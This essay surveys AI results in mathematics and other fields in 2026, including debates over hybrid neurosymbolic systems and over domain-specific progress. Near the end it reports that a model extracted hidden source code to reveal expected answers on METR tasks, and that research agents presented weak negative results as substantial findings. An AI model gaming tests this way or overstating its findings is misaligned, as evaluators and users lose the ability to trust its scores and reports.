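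Terence Tao of UCLA and 24 other Fields medallists published the most prominent criticism on 11 September, in a declaration that Tao (2026) reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that using such problems as benchmarks harms mathematics because AI companies and the mathematical community want different things.

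In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, Tao went further and said that "blind optimization of problem-solving" was now harming the field's long-term health. He told Bumiller that the rush was hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work, and he worried that companies were using problems mainly to test their models. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him comparing the results to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

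The Riemann proof clearly illustrates this criticism. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that it counts as mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

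The length of the Lean code makes the proof hard to read, but some of that length may be avoidable. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, and soon. He intends to write a proper explanation, and specialists have begun to turn the code into shorter arguments. Claude's August proof shows that AI-generated proofs don't have to be unintelligible, since two mathematicians studied it and soon restated it briefly. But that proof dealt with a much smaller problem, and people had to write the short version.

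People also chose nearly all the questions. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the Clay Institute selected the Millennium problems, and Sumner and Alpöge directed Claude to the zeta function. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude had to recognise that a failed attempt on one question had answered another. None of these results tests the ability to choose a question that will occupy a field for 50 years.

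It is harder to say whether the systems have built new theory. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating's first impression is that the November proof takes a completely different approach from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof. If the November proof's definitions turn out to be new and other mathematicians adopt them, Byrnes's claim that such systems cannot get far beyond the concepts in their training data will have failed its hardest test so far. But theta lifts and Stepanov's method are both much older than Claude, so at least part of the proof recombines existing ideas, and nobody has yet read enough of it to say how large that part is.

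## How much of the result is owed to the transformer

Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Lean and a number theorist who steered the search, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a shared library. Some researchers therefore credit such results to the combination of a neural network with search, symbolic checkers and stored memory, and deny that the results vindicate the transformer.

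### The hybrid view

The best-known defender of this view is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. He advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks alone are not enough. In a November interview, he said AI companies have been wrapping their models in conventional software since late 2023 and that nobody wants to admit it.

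Infobae's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code of more than 500,000 lines the company accidentally published in March 2026. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model specifies an action and the software carries it out. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much each part contributes, because what the model learned in training is stored in its weights, not in the code.

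Other researchers divide the work in a similar way. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposes that language models generate candidate plans and sound external checkers accept or reject them. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has long favoured using neural networks to guide a search through possible programs. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describes language models as flexible but unreliable at exact reasoning, and symbolic solvers as precise but rigid, so neither is enough alone.

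AlphaGeometry is perhaps the clearest example. According to Jiang and colleagues, its transformer proposes additions to a geometric figure, while a symbolic engine derives the consequences and checks them. Outside mathematics, Case and Danger built a solver for ARC-AGI-2 without any neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, which they say is better than either system alone.

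The calculation of how errors compound also supports the hybrid view. In the example of the 10,000-token proof, the transformer was almost certain to fail on its own, but adding a checker made success almost certain without any change to the transformer.

In May, Marcus (2026) called the industry's use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication". He repeated the claim in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) because Astra had written compact symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though he added that nobody knew how robust this ability was. Those descriptions support his belief that symbols are useful, but they give less support to the idea that engineers must build the symbols in, since Astra invented its own notation.

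Richard Sutton draws the opposite lesson from the history of AI. In an article carried by Scientific American, he says that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". Hardly anyone disputes that today's successful systems contain symbolic parts, but experiments can test whether the model could succeed without them and whether engineers need to prescribe how it reasons.

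### Four agents and nine problems

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, is useful here because its makers built it in four versions. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe them:

- Agent A, the basic version, has Gemini 3.1 Pro edit a Lean file that contains the theorem and a placeholder for the missing proof. Lean checks the file after each edit and returns any errors. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.
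- Agent B can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove them.
- Agent C instead has ten provers share a collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the provers develop the higher-ranked ones more often.
- Agent D, the full version, combines AlphaProof with the shared collection.

One problem it solved, Erdős problem 125, concerns two sets of whole numbers. The first contains the numbers that can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 1, and the second contains those that can be written that way in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any limit.

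They do not, because powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of the first set below 243 is 121, and the largest member of the second below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and any pair with a larger member adds up to at least 243, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The proof uses such near-coincidences repeatedly to thin out the sums.

In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the language model first guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline. AlphaProof, a specialised prover, filled in three of the four gaps but failed on the main one. The model identified this gap as too large and split it into smaller lemmas, one about finding close powers and another about the gap in the sums near them. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained, so the language model's contribution was the plan of the proof.

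Agent D attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, or 2.5 per cent, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The team then ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems, and Agent A solved all of them. This surprised the team, because simple loops had done badly on contest problems when the project began.

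The comparison is limited because the team never ran Agent A on the 344 problems that Agent D failed to solve. Agent A also had a hundred attempts at each problem. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler versions. On the other four problems with published cost curves, it cost about twice as much.

Changing the model made a much larger difference. With the same loop and access to Lean, Agent A solved none of the nine problems when it used smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof, a specialised hybrid that had nearly won olympiad gold two years earlier, also solved none when it ran on its own with its tree search. Lean's feedback was therefore not enough without a strong general model.

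### The same conjectures with a simpler harness

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the 492 sequence conjectures to ordinary language models with a command line, a text editor, Lean and mathematical software. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (about 30 per cent), GPT-5.5 about 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 22 per cent. Each success cost between $6 and $10 on average, about as much as with Nexus.

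The models were newer than the one in Nexus, so the harness doesn't explain the whole gap. Nexus's 44 results were also checked by hand to confirm that they matched the intended conjectures, but Adamczewski did not check the 147 this way. His own comparison of harnesses is cleaner because it keeps the models the same. Letting them delegate work to subagents and keep a permanent memory made no difference to their scores, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

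Some of these results relied partly on conventional computation. In 2013, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that fewer than 2(*p* − 1) terms of the sequence 2 − 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3, 16 − 4 and so on, taken in order, are always enough to produce every possible remainder on division by *n*, where *p* is the *n*th prime. A Claude model disproved this with *n* = 550,172, which needs at least 17,135,927 terms, while the conjecture allows fewer than 17,135,926. The model could not plausibly have settled this in a forward pass, so it had to write a proof that includes a very long calculation for Lean to carry out.

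### What removing a part costs

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a prover one part at a time and tested it on 100 Putnam problems. A language model that wrote complete Lean proofs without feedback solved about 5 per cent, even with 20 tries. Returning Lean's error messages to the model improved results the most, followed by memory of earlier attempts and then tools for searching Mathlib and the web. With all these parts and more room to reason, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7 per cent of the full PutnamBench.

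The 5 per cent measures the ability to write valid Lean as well as the ability to do mathematics, so it is weaker evidence for the hybrid view than it first appears. Many errors came from misremembered library names, and 56 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from faulty imports, the lines that load a library. A mathematician who knew the proof would also fail if they had to write it in Lean from memory, without error messages.

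The feedback also helped some models much more than others. Without it, they all scored about the same, but inside the agent, the Claude models proved roughly three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) introduces a better loop, also called h1, and finds that part of this difference came from the harness. Every h1 file already imports Mathlib, so faulty imports cannot occur, and the model can make small edits instead of rewriting the whole proof. On the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of the 100 problems with h1 and 18 with the minimal agent. With h1 it also overtook Claude Opus 4.5, which had beaten it with the minimal agent.

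Moalla and colleagues also varied h1's own parts:

| Change to h1 | Test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove library search, test runs and definition lookup | 100 Putnam problems | 69 | 49 |
| Remove the same tools | 100 advanced algebra problems | 63 | 49 |
| Remove the summary of lessons between rounds | 672 Putnam problems | 598 | 554 |
| Clear the context after every turn, not every ten | 100 Putnam problems | 72 | 50 |
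| Clear it after 200 turns, not ten | 100 Putnam problems | 72 | 60 |

Search mattered more in h1 than in the minimal agent, probably because h1 lets the model search again after trying what it found, whereas the minimal agent allows one round of searches per proof. The last two rows show that clearing the context window too often discards useful work, but letting it fill up also makes results worse, even though the text still fits.

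None of these parts prescribes a method of proof, and more elaborate systems that do prescribe one gained little. On five Erdős problems, with the same Gemini model, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time at $121 per success, while the full version of Nexus succeeded 76 per cent of the time at $317. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam for $81.52. Another system, Numina, had used a coordinator, several subagents and a budget of $1,000 on the same problem.

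### Proofs without a checker

The hybrid view is harder to defend when a model writes a proof in prose, because no symbolic program corrects the proof along the way. Lean may check the result later, but by then the model has found the argument.

The 2025 olympiad allows a rough comparison of systems with and without a proof checker. OpenAI's model reportedly won gold by writing its proofs in prose, without tools. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Harmonic's Aristotle reached the same level with a trained proof-search model, tree search and informal reasoning. At that level, a checker was evidently helpful but not necessary.

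*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, which Aristotle then translated into Lean. Most of these problems were easy, and one had appeared in a contest in China in 2012. In a more substantial case, *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that an idea from GPT-5.4 Pro about sets in which no number divides another led to a method that resolved several conjectures at once. The paper then formalises those results.

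OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the most impressive example. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* calls it in some ways more impressive than the Nexus results, because the language model apparently had to produce the whole argument without Lean checking each step. The article also cites Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on one to two per cent of Erdős problems, close to Nexus's 2.5 per cent. Formal feedback had therefore not yet produced a clearly higher success rate, although the sets of problems differ.

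Marcus could reply that a checker may have shaped the model during training. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues choose a move without search, but they learned from Stockfish, which searches. A language model trained on proofs that Lean had accepted would likewise depend partly on Lean. Marcus makes much the same point in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), where he says the October results might be a step towards general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. He also asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean verified it or worked with Lean repeatedly, which OpenAI did not explain in its initial report.

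### Undisclosed and mixed architectures

Some of these models may not be transformers in the strict sense. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their current models. Moalla and colleagues call most frontier models black boxes. Companies sometimes withhold the mathematics as well. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it.

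Some open models mix in other kinds of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have about three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token, much as a recurrent network does, so it needs far less memory for long texts. If a closed model uses such layers, its success is partly owed to recurrence.

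That would not necessarily remove the limits on depth. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proved that one common family of these recurrent layers also stays within TC0, because its updates are simple enough to combine in parallel. Such a model would have the same difficulty with a long list of cup swaps in a single pass.

The results that certainly come from ordinary transformers are more modest. They include GPT-f's proofs, the chess networks and the small models trained to track shuffles. Goedel-Prover-V2 also builds on a standard transformer, Qwen3. Models with undisclosed designs produced all the solutions to famous open problems between May and November 2026. But strong results on contest problems do not require a secret design, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, solved the 598 Putnam problems in the table.

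### Facts and names

If "the transformer" means a single forward pass, Marcus is right that it has not proved these theorems, because every prover described here wrote at least a chain of text and most made many attempts. If it means a model that reasons in writing within its window, it deserves credit for the olympiad medals and probably the unit distance result, but credit for most of the Lean results goes to a larger system. If it means the model together with its harness, Lean and the stored notes are part of what we are assessing, so the hybrid view and the claim that "the transformer" succeeded are compatible.

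Jiang and colleagues recommend assessing the whole workflow, including the tools, the computing budget and the human help. That suits a comparison with mathematicians, who also use software and libraries. It also avoids dividing the credit into percentages, which makes little sense when the model and the tools are both necessary. On the nine Erdős problems, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model reduced the score to zero, and on the Putnam problems, removing Lean's feedback reduced it nearly to zero.

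A factual disagreement remains about how much structure engineers should add. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and consider hybrid designs the most promising path. Recent comparisons support them on the value of a checker, but mostly support Sutton's doubts about prescribed methods. On 23 doctoral-level theorems, the structured system MerLean solved ten and h1 solved nine when both used Claude Opus 4.7. With the next version of Claude, h1 solved 13, but nobody tested MerLean with that version.

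Problem 125 is still an exception. The full version of Nexus solves it much more cheaply than the basic one, and all 16 of h1's attempts failed because Lean timed out. If a later model solves it reliably in a plain loop, that would strengthen Sutton's case against prescribed methods, but Marcus could still point out that the loop contains Lean.

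## Why some domains reach human level sooner than others

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean to check it, so success in mathematics may be a poor predictor of success in other fields. Programming contests, long software tasks, office work on a computer and AI research are useful to compare because researchers have measured AI against people in all four but judge the work in very different ways.

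### Four domains and their human baselines

Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a system that entered the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) covers computer use, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

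| Domain | Human baseline | Scoring rule | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (IOI 2026) | Best contestant, 498.27 of 600 points | Points for programs that pass the judges' tests | 535.4 points |
| Long software tasks | Skilled professionals who are new to the project | Mostly automatic tests | 50% success at 16 hours or more, 80% at about 4 hours |
| Computer use | Annotators who completed every task | Final state of the computer, with about 27 checkpoints per task | 20.6% of tasks completed, 54.8% partial credit |
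| AI research | Two unpublished conference papers | Review by the papers' own authors | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both rejected |

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring together the world's best competitive programmers, so a win there is better evidence that AI exceeds human level than a win at a student contest. In 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access, but OpenAI sponsored the event. A year earlier, at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the students' five-hour limit, The Decoder (2025) reported. Google DeepMind (2025) says its Gemini model solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams.

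METR's software figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's later models have since succeeded. The four-hour figure for 80 per cent reliability comes from the chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines with length. If the two horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, β would be 1, and the model would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because a few faulty tasks would badly distort them. METR (2026) points out that if models could never score above 98 per cent, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot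 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true gap between the two reliability levels may be larger than fourfold.

In one of the computer-use tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives midway, recover employee details from an old report and ask the user about an inconsistency. Across all the tasks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent and earned 54.8 per cent of the available credit. Because completed tasks earn full credit, it averaged only about 43 per cent on the rest. Newer models may well do better.

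Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own, but they tested their ideas on small or invented datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but neither was a borderline case.

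### Checks that an agent can use while it works

AI research offers the best test of whether some domains reach human level sooner because their answers are easy to check, since only some of its tasks can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed metric, including a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In their own study, no program could score the answer, and the agents failed. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, but both require much the same technical knowledge and programming, so the lack of an automatic score is a plausible reason for the failure.

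The results on computer use complicate this explanation. Programs do most of the scoring in *OSWorld 2.0*, yet agents still fail most tasks. The scoring programs examine the computer only after the agent has finished, so the agents had to check their own work, and they spent less than 7 per cent of their budget on finding and repairing errors. A contest system, by contrast, can submit a program, learn that it failed and try again. OpenAI's system solved its last ICPC problem on the ninth submission.

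Feedback also has to help the agent decide what to do next. The research agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Across dozens of rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An error message from Lean identifies a step that fails, but a complaint that an experiment is badly designed doesn't tell the agent how to design a better one.

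Automatic tests can also mislead. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Proof assistants are much harder to exploit in this way, so mathematics provides a training signal that is unusually reliable as well as easy to obtain.

### Where the practice material comes from

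Competitive programming offers plenty of problems to train on. Ginsburg's system used 22,000 of them, along with reasoning written by other models. On the 2025 IOI problems, training raised a small model's score by 161 points, from 130 to 291. Generating, testing and improving several solutions then added 177 points, bringing the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. This suggests that neither training nor the work at test time explains the success alone. The method resembles expert iteration in theorem proving because both use a test to separate good answers from bad ones.

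Realistic office tasks are much scarcer. Companies rarely publish complete workflows, because these often contain sensitive data or depend on private software. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that many tasks invented by a language model strung together unrelated operations or left loopholes, so a small group of trained annotators produced about 90 per cent of the benchmark by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on the earlier version of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. So the model could already operate a computer but lacked the ability to keep a long piece of work in order.

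Research papers are plentiful, but they usually leave out abandoned approaches. That may be one reason the agents in the Kirgis study were bad at giving up on an approach. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Nobody has yet tested whether training on records of failed projects would help.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that software horizons have grown partly because of what companies choose to train on. When it was written, METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, and many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises of a kind that developers deliberately target. If the essay is right, the horizons show real progress at those tasks but are a weak guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

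### Length against the context window

The content of a task evidently matters a great deal to whether a model succeeds, beyond the task's length. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. METR now runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If long tasks were hard mainly because errors accumulate, a model should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at any task near its horizon. With an even chance each time, all six attempts would have the same result on only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent, of tasks.

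Task length doesn't explain the order in which domains reach human level either. The median computer-use task takes a person 1.6 hours, well below the length at which Mythos Preview completes 80 per cent of software tasks. The context window also seems large enough. An average computer-use task takes 318 tool calls, so if each adds 2,000 tokens, the full record of 636,000 tokens would fit in a million-token window. The research agents spent less than half of their model-use budget and stopped with hours left.

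Still, the agents forgot instructions and lost track of constraints, as we would expect of models that use a long context badly. On the longest computer-use tasks, full completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. A larger window wouldn't necessarily help, because the model may be overlooking information that is already in the window.

### Knowledge gained on the job

A contest problem contains everything a competitor needs to know about it. METR designs its software tasks to be similarly self-contained. The people who set its baselines have about five years of experience on average but have not worked on the project before. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

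Measured horizons are far shorter inside companies. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that their models reach an 80 per cent success rate only on real internal tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give a figure 33 times higher for OpenAI. Naam says an expert may work up to ten times as fast as METR's baseline programmers, so familiarity with the work could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three for messy instructions, judgement and errors in the extrapolation. This division is rough, and Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

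We would expect this kind of gap if the lack of continual learning holds models back, but part of it could close without changing the weights. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn unfamiliar rules within a session if the harness preserves its reasoning. The agents in the Kirgis study lacked a researcher's sense of when a result is good enough to publish, and it is less clear that saved text can convey that.

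### Limits of architecture and limits of training

The context window is the only one of these explanations that is clearly architectural, and a harness can ease that limit by storing text outside the model. A shortage of checks or practice tasks is a limit of the training signal, because developers could add more of either and train the same network on them.

Knowledge gained on the job falls between the two. Developers could keep training a deployed model, but how much it learns from a single experience depends on the architecture and the training method. Networks also need more examples than people do, so a shortage of practice data limits them more.

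Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might still struggle outside abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, for example with planning a wedding. Some of METR's newest results fit this view. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

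The opposing view is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works wherever someone can test the outcome, not only in mathematics. For example, a model could learn to file expense claims once somebody has built a realistic copy of the software for it to practise in. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas including computer use and self-driving, and METR's later summary of that work describes similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels. This suggests that some domains lag behind others while improving in much the same way.

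These views are compatible for work that people can easily test, but they differ on whether skills learned there carry over to choosing a research question or judging an argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers limited evidence on this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Researchers mainly used the models as assistants, so people may still have supplied the judgement. METR cautioned that its measure could overstate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

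Below-human performance in a domain today doesn't by itself show that the architecture is the limit. In 2024, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the IOI and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later it reached the 98th percentile, and in 2026 Ginsburg's system outscored every contestant. The case for an architectural limit would be much stronger if models kept failing in a domain after training on as much well-scored practice as programming contests provide. Models have not yet had that much practice in office work or open-ended research.
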